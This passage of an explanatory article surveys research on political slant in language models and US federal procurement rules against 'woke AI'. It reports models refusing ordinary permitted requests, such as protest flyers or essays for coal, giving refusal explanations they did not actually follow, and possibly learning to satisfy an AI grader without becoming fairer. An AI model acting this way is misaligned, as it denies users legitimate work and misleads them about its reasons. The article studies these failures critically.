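The enclosed area ranged from 0.3% of the map for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though Gemini's default position was well to the left. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 both sat almost exactly at the centre by default, so they would have looked equally neutral on an ordinary quiz. But GPT-4 covered 45% of the map and DeepSeek-V2 less than 6%, so a user who wanted a forceful case for any side would have had a much better chance with GPT-4.

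Most models would also move further toward the liberal left than toward authoritarian positions or the libertarian right, which combines free markets with social liberty. This could mean that a libertarian gets a milder essay than a socialist. However, the roles were extreme, and rules against harmful content may have blocked some authoritarian essays for reasons unrelated to party politics. Some of the smaller models may just have played their roles badly. The area also doesn't measure how good the arguments are. The study is therefore better evidence of how models handle extreme positions than of how they handle an ordinary Republican's request for a speech, which Anthropic's matched pairs test more directly.

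### Refusals to criticise governments

The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on how Meta moderates its platforms, examined a kind of unequal treatment that tests of American politics would miss. In March 2026 it asked ten models, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about the authorities in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The board chose four targets in each place, such as a named leader and the government as a whole, and repeated every request five times.

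The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The requests came from Australia, so the laws in question did not apply to the person asking. The board had switched off the cloud providers' optional content filters, so most refusals probably came from the models themselves and not from a separate output check.

Averages hide large differences between models. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request for a flyer against China's president, Xi Jinping, or Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, and sometimes explained that it would not criticise any political leader. Yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, so it evidently did not follow its stated policy. Such explanations, like ChatGPT's mention of its "programming", are poor evidence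 of why a model refuses, and the board warns that they can mislead users.

The refusals are easier to defend as protection for a user in Thailand, who could go to prison for a flyer insulting the king, than for a user in Australia or an exile whose government wants to suppress the flyer everywhere. The risk of prison also doesn't explain the results for Taiwan, a democracy that protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as sensitive because of the dispute with China, much as ChatGPT may have learned to treat Trump's name as a warning sign. The board could not determine the cause of any of these patterns.

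Requests for opinions produced a different result. The models declined to give a yes or no 41% of the time for both groups of countries. When they did answer, they were more likely to say the user should support a permissive government than a restrictive one. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to join a protest against a restrictive government, often because of the danger to protesters. Counting every such answer as support for the regime would misread many of them.

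The board's test shows that a high score for even-handedness in American politics doesn't extend to the rest of the world. The test used a small number of prompts, and it cannot show whether a model favours the left or the right in any country. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had Anthropic's own system prompt and refused 3% of requests. The board instead gave it a one-line instruction to be helpful and follow the user's instructions exactly, which should have made refusals rarer.

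### How Republicans and Democrats see the same answers

In all these tests, researchers or AI graders decided what counted as slanted. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let readers decide instead. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The participants compared answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written them, and judged their partisan slant.

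Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward the Democrats. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Google's models therefore did better than OpenAI's whether the judge was Claude, a newspaper or a large group of voters.

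The most telling result is that both parties noticed a lean. If only Republicans had noticed one, their answers might have reflected their own distance from the middle or their distrust of technology companies. Democrats had much less reason to complain about chatbot answers that favoured their side.

Westwood and his colleagues also gave the models a simple instruction to be neutral. The models' answers then expressed more ambivalence, and readers saw less left lean in them. The change was largest among Republicans, and users reported being more satisfied. Since one sentence can reduce the slant, it depends partly on how the developer has set up the model, wherever the slant first came from.

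Perceived slant is good evidence of how an answer comes across, which a company needs to know if it wants both parties to trust its chatbot. It is weaker evidence of whether the answer is fair. A reader who rejects climate science may call an accurate paragraph about the cause of global warming left-wing. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing topics that depend mostly on values rather than facts.

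Readers also can't notice a missing argument they have never heard. Suppose a chatbot writes a calm paragraph about the minimum wage, with phrases like "supporters believe" and "critics worry", but leaves out the best evidence on one side. Most readers would probably rate it as neutral. A blunter paragraph with all the evidence might seem more slanted. The instruction to be neutral made the models sound more ambivalent, so some of the improvement may have been in tone rather than coverage.

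Testing whether answers change people's minds would not show whether a chatbot is biased either. Stray argues that a shift toward Joe Biden among users who talk to a chatbot is not by itself evidence of bias. They may have heard better arguments, which would be legitimate, or the chatbot may have left out something important. To find out which, someone has to read the answers and check them against what both sides could have said.

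### Companies that grade their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the questions for their own tests of political bias, chose the definition of bias and used one of their own models as the grader. Both companies have reasons to want a good result. Anthropic published its scores four months after President Trump's order against "woke AI", although Fortune (2025) judged that Anthropic's push for neutrality went "well beyond the typical marketing language".

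Even if a company doesn't cheat, its model and its grader may have learned the same assumptions about what a reasonable answer looks like. If neither has learned the best argument for school vouchers, the model will leave it out and the grader won't penalize the omission. OpenAI's test is particularly exposed to this problem because GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers as well as those of older models, and OpenAI's main finding was that the GPT-5 models had improved. OpenAI also says it built the test to help train its models, and training a model against a grader may teach it to satisfy that grader without making its answers fairer.

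Anthropic has a better defence. Its grader scored models from Google and xAI slightly ahead of Claude, which a grader strongly biased towards its own maker would be unlikely to do. Anthropic also had other models regrade a sample. On whether a pair was even-handed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time and with OpenAI's GPT-5 92% of the time. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

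These figures are less impressive than they look. If two graders each approved 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 82% of them by chance, since both would approve 81% and both would reject 1%. Agreement of 92% is a little over halfway from there to perfect agreement. Models can also agree and still be wrong, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can share a blind spot. The human graders may have agreed less often because they noticed different things.

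In an appendix, Anthropic explains that the two companies' graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only noted that the issue was complex instead of doing what the user had asked, and some in which one side's case was clearly better argued. Claude failed these pairs. Most people would probably agree with Claude's grades, since a user who asks for an argument and gets a remark about complexity has in effect been refused. But the disagreement means that part of Llama 4's low score depends on how the grader interprets "even-handed".

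Independent researchers who use AI graders have the same problem. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. If a grader made the same mistakes with chatbots' answers, it would exaggerate a left lean and overlook a right one. An AI grader's errors can therefore make a company's model look more or less biased than it is.

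A fairer check would have several companies' models grade the same answers. Suppose company A's grader scores A's model 94 and B's model 89, while B's grader scores them 91 and 92. Each grader ranks its own company's model first. Either a grader favours its maker's model or the two apply the rules differently, and a panel of Republicans and Democrats could read the disputed answers to find out which. Anthropic has published enough of its test for outsiders to run this check. OpenAI's post gives only ten sample questions and a simplified version of the grading instructions, which is not enough to repeat its test.

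## Can slant be trained out without making models less useful?

A chatbot that refused every political request would treat the left and the right alike but be useless to both, so a developer that wants to remove a slant has to keep the model answering. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tried this with Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights. They built a test of unequal treatment, trained the model to treat the two sides more alike, and compared it with leading commercial models.

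### Fifty pairs of topics

The test has 50 pairs of topics, each with one topic that Americans associate with the left and one they associate with the right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The researchers made the same requests about both topics, using four judgements (good, bad, right and wrong) and five wordings, including "Tell me how good X is" and "Argue that X is good". This makes 1,000 pairs of answers for each model.

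An AI judge, GPT-5.5, then scored the answers for framing and helpfulness. For framing, it read the two answers together and gave the pair 0 for no political bias, 1 for slight bias or 2 for frequent bias. It used a list of 38 techniques, such as writing that one side "noted" something while the other "alleged" it. For helpfulness, it scored each answer separately and took off points for refusals, lectures, heavy hedging and claims without specific evidence. Phan and colleagues converted both sets of scores to percentages, with 100% the best.

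Phan and colleagues used two measures, framing and helpfulness, because a model can score well on one while doing badly on the other. A model that hedges on everything scores well on framing, since it is equally cautious about both sides. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, scored 48.6% for framing, higher than any of the newer commercial models in the main comparison, but only 24.4% for helpfulness. A model that goes along with every prompt scores well on helpfulness, but Phan and colleagues expect it to do badly on framing, because each answer manipulates the reader in whichever direction the prompt leans.

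It is less clear that the second model is cheating. The judge is told to look for differences between the two answers, so a model that argued every case with equal force ought to do well on both measures. Alex Epstein would have been happy with such a model. Grok 4.1 Fast came fairly close on the "Argue that" prompts, scoring 71.0% for framing and 99.5% for helpfulness.

### Criticising Islam and Christianity

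In one pair, GPT-5.5 received matching requests to criticise Islam and Christianity. It began its answer on Islam by saying it couldn't help with "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion". It then listed problems such as blasphemy laws in some countries, theocratic government and extremist movements, and stressed that nearly two billion Muslims hold widely varying beliefs. For Christianity, it offered "a strong critique" under ten headings, including the cover-up of sexual abuse, colonialism, patriarchy and hypocrisy.

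The first answer also blames the harm on governments, extremists and particular interpretations of Islam, while the second blames it mostly on Christianity itself and its institutions. Neither answer looks outrageous on its own, and the second does credit Christianity with inspiring abolitionists and civil rights activists.

GPT-5.5's stated reason for treating Islam more gently was that it would not make a blanket attack on any religion, but it did not apply that rule to Christianity. Someone could instead defend the gentler treatment on the grounds that Muslims are a minority in America.

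### Multiplying balance by helpfulness

For training, Phan and colleagues took about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and wrote 1,000 prompts of two kinds. Half asked how good or bad a particular left-wing or right-wing position was. On these, the model lost points for refusing and earned the most for answers that took the requested position, cited specific evidence and dealt with strong objections in a measured tone.

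The other half asked only "Tell me about" a topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two sample texts in advance. Its instructions were to act as a secret left-wing activist for one and a secret right-wing activist for the other, while appearing neutral and making no false claims. Gemini then judged where Qwen's answer fell between the two texts. An answer midway between them earned 4 framing points, one with some slant earned 2, and one as slanted as either text earned 1. Gemini also rated how much substance the answer had, which was worth 0, 1 or 3 points. The reward was:

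reward = framing points × helpfulness points

| | No real substance (0) | Sits on the fence (1) | Reaches a conclusion (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As slanted as a sample text (1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Some slant (2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced (4) | 0 | 4 | 12 |

The researchers multiplied the points for balance and substance, so an answer with no substance earns nothing, however balanced it is. If they had added the points, a balanced answer with no substance would have earned 4 (4 + 0), the same as a heavily slanted answer with real substance (1 + 3). The model could then have earned a decent reward by writing bland summaries.

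The table also gives 6 points to a somewhat slanted answer that reaches a conclusion and 4 to a balanced one that doesn't, a choice some developers would reject. Gemini accepted qualified conclusions but favoured answers that committed to a judgement. OpenAI's rulebook, by contrast, calls for no verdict on most moral questions.

### What the training changed

| Model | Framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
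| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Both scores rose substantially, so in this experiment the researchers did not have to rely on refusals to improve balance. But the framing score still corresponds to an average bias mark of about 0.77 on the judge's scale from 0 to 2. That is down from 1.58, but closer to "slight bias" than to none.

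Qwen's lead over the commercial models also comes partly from the wording of the prompts. Its training included prompts that began "Tell me how good" or "Tell me how bad", much like two of the five wordings in the test. On the "Argue that" prompts, which are the closest to Epstein's request, Grok 4.1 Fast beat the trained Qwen on both measures. Grok did far worse on "Tell me how good X is" and similar prompts, where its framing score was 18.0%. But Qwen also improved on wordings it was not trained on. Its framing score on "Argue that" prompts rose from 20.2% to 60.5%.

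Three other AI judges scored the same answers. For framing, the trained model got 59.8% from Claude, 56.6% from Gemini and 45.2% from DeepSeek, while the untrained model got between 17% and 23%. Gemini had supplied the rewards during training but did not give the highest score, which makes it less likely that Qwen had only learned to produce answers that Gemini scores highly.

A system prompt did not work as well. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Some of that loss occurred because the instructions tell Claude to end a persuasive text with opposing views, while the judge takes off marks for more than a brief caveat.

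The training carried over to other tests, though unevenly. On the matched requests from Anthropic's test, Qwen's score rose from 82% to 98%, and its refusals fell from 4% to zero. Another test estimated how many people with a given political label, such as liberal or conservative, the model would trade for a fixed number of moderates. The value it placed on a labeled group typically differed from the value it placed on moderates by a factor of about 28 before the training and about 5 afterward.

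Qwen's policy preferences moved much less. The researchers had it choose between proposals for the American government and placed it on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. It moved from −8.1 to −5.0, so it still clearly preferred Democratic policies and might still recommend them to a user who took no side.

Phan and colleagues measured usefulness only on political prompts. They do not report whether the model became worse at mathematics, programming or other ordinary work.

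### Rules with adjustable weights

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, did check for some side effects. They also dealt with a weakness of ordinary reward models, which give a single score without showing what earned it. They started from Claude's constitution, a long public document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave, and had a Claude model turn it into 329 separate rules. One rule, for example, measures whether an answer overstates its certainty. The experiments used 89 of the rules, and the reward was a weighted sum:

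reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

Each s is the answer's score on one rule, and each w is that rule's weight. To get starting weights, the researchers had a model rank answers by how well they followed the constitution, then calculated which weights best predicted the model's rankings.

One rule measures how fully an answer develops liberal arguments, and another does the same for conservative ones. Suppose answer A scores 3 on the liberal rule and 1 on the conservative rule, answer B scores the reverse, and each rule has a weight of 0.5. The two answers tie at 2 points. If the developer changes the weights to 0.3 for the liberal rule and 0.7 for the conservative one, A gets 1.6 points and B gets 2.4. Training the model to imitate the higher-scoring answers will then move it to the right.

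Gaebler and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. They used 2,000 questions on 25 American political topics and had an AI judge rate the lean of each answer from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). All three models moved in the direction of the weights. They also moved on seven topics the researchers had kept out of training, including climate and energy. Gemma and Qwen could reach or pass both ends of the range the researchers found among existing models.

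Performance was broadly stable on 200 knowledge questions and 200 instruction-following tests, though Qwen and GPT-OSS generally followed instructions less well than before training, while Gemma followed them better. Giving helpfulness more weight in the reward also made some of the most conservative versions more liberal, so the weights were not fully independent.

Gemma's starting weights rewarded flattery, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see this because the weights were readable; a single score would have hidden it. When they penalised flattery instead, the model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user liked it. An auditor could look for a political slant in the same way, provided the rules cover it and the AI models apply them accurately.

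### A model that corrects its own summaries

Developers can also try to remove slant after the model has written a draft. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) had five small models summarise 100 videos of US congressional proceedings, using hostile prompts that demanded a partisan summary. Each model wrote a draft, reviewed it for loaded language and partisan framing, and then rewrote it using the review and the transcript.

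An AI judge rated neutrality from 1 to 5. The researchers report that the average rose from 2.14 to 4.56, slightly above the 4.24 for summaries written without any partisan instruction. The 2.14 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results, in which the five slanted baselines average about 1.72 and came from a different prompt. It is fairer to compare the first and last drafts of the same run. Those averages rose from about 2.47 to 4.49 without extra guidance, and from 3.47 to 4.56 when the models had step-by-step instructions for the first draft.

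The improvement is large either way, but the slant came from the prompt. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can resist a partisan instruction. Detecting its own slant is harder, because the model would review the draft with the same blind spots it had when writing it. The models also had a transcript to check against, and no such document exists for whether the death penalty is right.

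Self-correction could make a chatbot less useful, too. The method treats a partisan summary as an error even though the user asked for one. If a company applied it to every political answer, a speechwriter who wanted a one-sided speech would get a neutral report.

### Choosing which topics are opposites

Phan and colleagues picked their 50 pairs by hand, and a model's score depends on which pairs they picked. Pro-choice and pro-life are a natural pair, but empathy and logic are not. It is also hard to say how to fairly compare Whole Foods, a grocery chain, with Cracker Barrel, a restaurant chain.

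In a worse pair, the model has to argue that systemic racism is good and that rugged individualism is good. Systemic racism is a left-wing topic because people on the left complain about it, and hardly any of them would want an essay in its favour. A model that praised rugged individualism but declined to praise systemic racism would lose marks for helpfulness and perhaps for framing, although most people in both parties would probably approve of its choice.

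None of the pairs is about energy. A tester who wanted to include Epstein's request could pair fossil fuels with renewables, nuclear power or a ban on fossil fuels. A model could look fair in one comparison and unfair in another.

Equal treatment can mislead when the evidence is unequal. If nine good studies found a policy harmful and one found it harmless, one sample text could focus on the nine and the other on the one, without either containing a false statement. An accurate answer would be closer to the first text, so the judge might call it somewhat slanted and give it 6 points, while an answer that treated the two findings as equally strong could get 12. The judge's list of techniques does include false balance, and Phan and colleagues say their method leaves consensus positions alone, but they did not test whether the trained model's factual answers stayed accurate.

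The midpoint also depends on which AI model writes the sample texts. Gemini produced clearly different left-wing and right-wing texts for 94.4% of topics, and GPT-5.5 for 11.7%. GPT-5.5 also refused or leaned the wrong way on 1.9% of the right-wing texts and on none of the left-wing ones. Training on GPT-5.5's texts would have given Qwen a different midpoint. AI models wrote the sample texts, scored the training and graded the test, so it is unknown whether Republicans and Democrats would see the same improvement.

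### An adjustment does not reveal its direction

A small change to the reward that made Qwen more balanced could have made it more partisan instead. A developer could give the 4 framing points to answers with a mild left-wing slant rather than to balanced ones, and keep the prompts, the judge and the rest of the training the same. In Gaebler and colleagues' method, the direction of the shift depends on which weight the developer raises, the liberal or the conservative one.

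In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant, and its score on Anthropic's matched requests fell from 82.0% to 49.8%. When they instead labelled each training article with its slant and later asked the model for "UNBIASED" writing, it scored 64.8%, recovering part of the loss. The model trained with labels refused 0.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the original model. The judge and the model that wrote the articles both came from Anthropic, so Harris and colleagues treat the results as only a rough guide.

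A company can train political leanings into a model on purpose, as critics such as Marc Andreessen rightly say. But a company would also have to adjust its model's political answers to reduce a slant, so the adjustments alone don't prove that it favours one side. A company's statement that it trains for neutrality is equally weak evidence. To find out the direction of the adjustments, an outsider would need to see what the training rewarded or compare the model's answers before and after training.

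### A trial with real users

The gains may not hold in ordinary use. Phan and colleagues tested single English prompts about American and Western politics, and they acknowledge that a bias may appear only after a user has revealed a political opinion during a long conversation. Such cues might also reactivate the partisan structure that, according to *The Neutral Mask*, training leaves inside a model. Other languages add another difficulty. Across 16 languages, Amayuelas and colleagues found unequal treatment in 14.5% of matched texts for and against a position, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. The imbalance ran in the same direction in all 11 models.

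A company could answer this question with a randomised trial. It would train two versions of its chatbot that differed only in the consistency training, and randomly assign users to one or the other for several weeks. Both versions would keep the company's usual system prompt, web search and output checks. With users' consent, outsiders would sample the political conversations, including long ones and ones in other languages. Republicans and Democrats, or their counterparts elsewhere, would rate the answers without knowing which version wrote them, and specialists would check the facts. The outsiders would also send both versions matched requests that the company had not seen.

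The trial would not need to be large. If the training cut the share of one-sided answers from 20% to 15%, about 900 political conversations per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. If 1 conversation in 100 is political, the company would need about 90,000 conversations per version in total, which it could collect quickly if its chatbot were popular. It would also have to compare how often users of each version got working code, correct sums and usable letters, since the training succeeds only if it reduces slant without making the chatbot worse at these tasks.

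## Who may set the rules, and what must be disclosed?

A company could run such a trial on its own users, but outsiders cannot make it run one or publish the results. The American government has more leverage because it is the world's largest buyer of goods and services. In July 2025 President Trump turned the complaint about "woke" chatbots into a condition for selling language models to the government.

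### Executive Order 14319

Trump's order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows federal agencies to buy only those models that developers have built according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
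- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", short for diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers, unless the user prompts them or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

Trump gave three examples of the problem without naming the companies. One model, clearly Google's Gemini, changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Another refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third model's answer was that nobody should "misgender" another person, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples concern pictures, although the binding parts of the order cover only models that write text.

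The order's description of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which is dishonest whatever the motive. But it also includes "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many scholars use and others reject. The order doesn't name any right-wing dogma.

Trump's order applies only to federal purchasing, so it does not directly affect the version of ChatGPT that the public uses. He wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market.

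### What vendors must hand over

In December 2025 the White House budget director issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies how to apply the order. The memorandum repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". As Axios pointed out in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), the word "woke" appears only in the title of the order.

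Agencies must ask every vendor for four things: a policy on acceptable use, a summary document such as a system card, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Vendors do not have to address political slant in any of these. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that many developers already publish at least some of this information.

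An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it. It can request the system prompt, the types of answer that filters block, and the results of bias tests, including tests with pairs of political prompts. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with any other government's laws, and what a reseller added to someone else's model. Vought's list does not include the raters' instructions or the ratings, though an agency could try to get them by asking about training that affects factual accuracy. He told agencies to avoid demanding model weights where feasible.

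The contract must treat the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the vendor then pays to remove the model. Crowell & Moring also warn of liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that make false claims for government money.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It does not ban any particular model, so each agency has to decide from the vendor's documents whether a model complies.

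### How agencies changed the test

The Department of the Interior's *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) set out purchasing procedures in February. The Pentagon took until October 20 to issue contract templates and tell its buyers that compliance was mandatory, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

The Department of Energy went further than the order. Its contract clause, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), forbids a model to "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior". Under that wording, neither good intentions nor disclosure is a defence for the developer. The contractor must test for bias, with matched prompts where feasible, and pay to fix any material, systematic bias the government finds. It must also describe,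 on request, the system prompts that affect the model's behaviour. If it fails to correct a problem in time, the department can withhold payment.

Read literally, the Energy Department's clause would exclude many leading models. Under Trump's order, OpenAI could reply that it did not intend the left lean in GPT-5.5's answers, but the department's clause would require OpenAI to remove that lean.

The clause also protects "any" viewpoint, including mistaken ones. If an employee asks what burning coal does to the climate, a truthful answer disfavours the view that it does nothing. The same clause requires truth-seeking, but it has no rule for deciding which principle takes priority when the two conflict.

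The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, moved in the opposite direction. Its June 2026 draft kept the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and drew more than 75 comments. One trade group objected that contractors who only operate somebody else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for a standard of commercially reasonable effort, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性*.

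The final version, which became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, mostly drops the neutrality language. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA also capped the removal costs at 25% of the affected order, so a vendor that lost a $2 million order would owe at most $500,000. The government may still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", a term nobody has defined, and may suspend a model at any time.

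As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of an agency refusing or ending a contract under the order.

### Three interventions on energy

Three hypothetical interventions show how much depends on the wording. In the first, a developer adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to recommend wind and solar power ahead of other sources, and keeps the line secret. In the second, a developer publishes a rule that the model should present both sides of energy debates. In the third, a developer installs an output check to stop dangerous advice about mines and explosives, but it wrongly blocks essays favouring coal.

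| Intervention | Trump's order | Energy Department's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Secret instruction to favour renewables | Violation | Violation |
| The same instruction, shown to users | Probably allowed | Violation |
| Published rule to present both sides | Allowed | Allowed |
| Output check that wrongly blocks arguments for coal | Probably allowed | Contractor must fix it |

The instruction is deliberate and hidden from users, and a standing preference for one source of power includes a value judgement. If the developer displays the instruction beside the chat window, the judgement becomes "readily accessible" and the exception applies, even though the answers don't change. An official could still argue that the instruction manipulates answers in favour of a dogma, because the exception applies only to the sentence about developers' intentions.

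The rule to present both sides is also a value judgement, as Fisher and colleagues would point out, but the developer has published it. The rule would break the truth-seeking principle only if the model also gave two sides on settled factual questions, such as whether burning coal releases carbon dioxide.

The faulty output check does the most harm to someone who wants an essay arguing for coal, because that person gets nothing. Yet nobody intended this, so it probably doesn't violate the order's ban on intentional judgements. Sam Altman called ChatGPT's 2022 refusal to argue for fossil fuels "unintended", and that refusal would probably not have violated the order either. But if users report the problem and the developer leaves the check running, knowing that it blocks only one side, an agency could reasonably call the result intentional. Under M-26-04, a developer that refuses to correct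 a violation can lose its contract.

Trump's order therefore regulates developers' intentions and disclosures much more than the model's answers. That fits the complaint about hidden programming, but it does little about the left lean that most tests find, because nobody has shown that most of that lean is deliberate.

M-26-04 also leaves a gap in the disclosure rule, because the vendor gives its documents to the agency that buys the model, but Trump's exception depends on what the "end user" can readily find. An Energy Department official could have the system prompt on file even though the analyst who uses the chatbot has never seen it.

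### Pressure outside the purchasing rules

The government's best-known move against an AI company was over military use, not its model's political answers. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 he declared Claude a supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Trump called Anthropic a radical-left, woke company over the refusal, 商傳媒 reports.

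Courts have disagreed about the administration's actions against Anthropic. In August a federal judge ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Popular AI (2026) explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the Pentagon remained free to do so but could not extend a contract dispute into a campaign against the company. In September, in a separate challenge under a 2018 security law, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

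This dispute is still relevant to political slant because a company that has seen a rival lose government business may change its model's answers before anyone asks it to. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disagreements with the Pentagon.

In July 2025, two weeks before Trump's order, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He complained that chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism, and he demanded internal records about how the companies had designed their products. Any such ranking puts someone last, and who that is depends on which acts and statements count. Bailey's demand concerned chatbots that the public uses, which Trump's order does not cover.

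### A safeguard or a threat to speech

Supporters of the order can make a good case without claiming that chatbots are part of a plot. Suppose an agency uses a chatbot to summarise 50,000 public comments on a proposed gas pipeline. If a hidden instruction makes the chatbot play down the comments in favour, the official who reads the summary won't know, and the commenters can't switch to another supplier. A government that pays for the tool is entitled to ask about such instructions. David Sacks added that models built around DEI could lead to "algorithmic discrimination", Hansen reported in the trade publication MeriTalk.

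Critics answer that "neutral" will mean whatever the officials in charge want. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other organisations in asking GSA to delete the neutrality requirements from its June draft. They warned that undefined standards, combined with government-written tests, could push developers to change their models to suit a particular administration. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that after GSA cut most of this wording, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation still worried that "ideological content" could be a euphemism for opinions that officials dislike.

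The free-speech objection is weakest when an agency chooses a tool for its own staff, just as it may choose what goes into a leaflet it pays for. The objection is stronger if the purchasing rules change the models everyone else uses. That could happen because Trump's order covers how a model was "developed", and companies usually sell one model to many customers. A developer could avoid this by giving agencies a separate system prompt or a separately tuned version, much as xAI does for its business customers. But a company that wanted to save money or stay on good terms with the White House might adjust the main model instead.

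Some critics also expect the rules to push models to the right, since the order lists only left-wing ideas as dogma. A shift to the right would be weak evidence that the rules are slanted, because most models lean left and even a fair rule would move them that way. The critics would have better evidence if agencies treated right-leaning models more leniently, for example if an agency rejected GPT-5.5 for one-sided answers about taxes but accepted Grok 4.3 despite one-sided answers on trans rights.

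There is also a case for requiring disclosure and dropping the neutrality standard. McSherry wants models tested for bias, but under requirements that contractors and reasonably well-informed members of the public can understand. A disclosure rule could keep Vought's document requests and let each buyer decide which slant, if any, it can accept. Officials would not have to define neutrality and would have less power to punish an opinion.

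But disclosing a system prompt or rulebook won't reveal a slant that nobody intended, because nobody wrote it down. The developer could truthfully hand over every instruction it had, and the coal essays would still be missing. Disclosure without a neutrality standard would therefore have to include test results as well as instructions. Even after reading all the documents, an employee whose agency has chosen a slanted chatbot may have no alternative.

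### What outsiders would need

M-26-04 does not require agencies to publish the documents vendors give them, so researchers and voters who want to check a company's claims may never see them. The evidence they would need also depends on the claim.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could check | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Dated copies of the system prompt | Whether a standing instruction favours one side | Helps users get round safety instructions |
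| Raters' instructions and a sample of ratings | Whether training rewarded one side's arguments | Reveals training methods to rivals |
| Blocked answers on matched requests | Whether the output check treats both sides alike | Shows attackers what the check misses |
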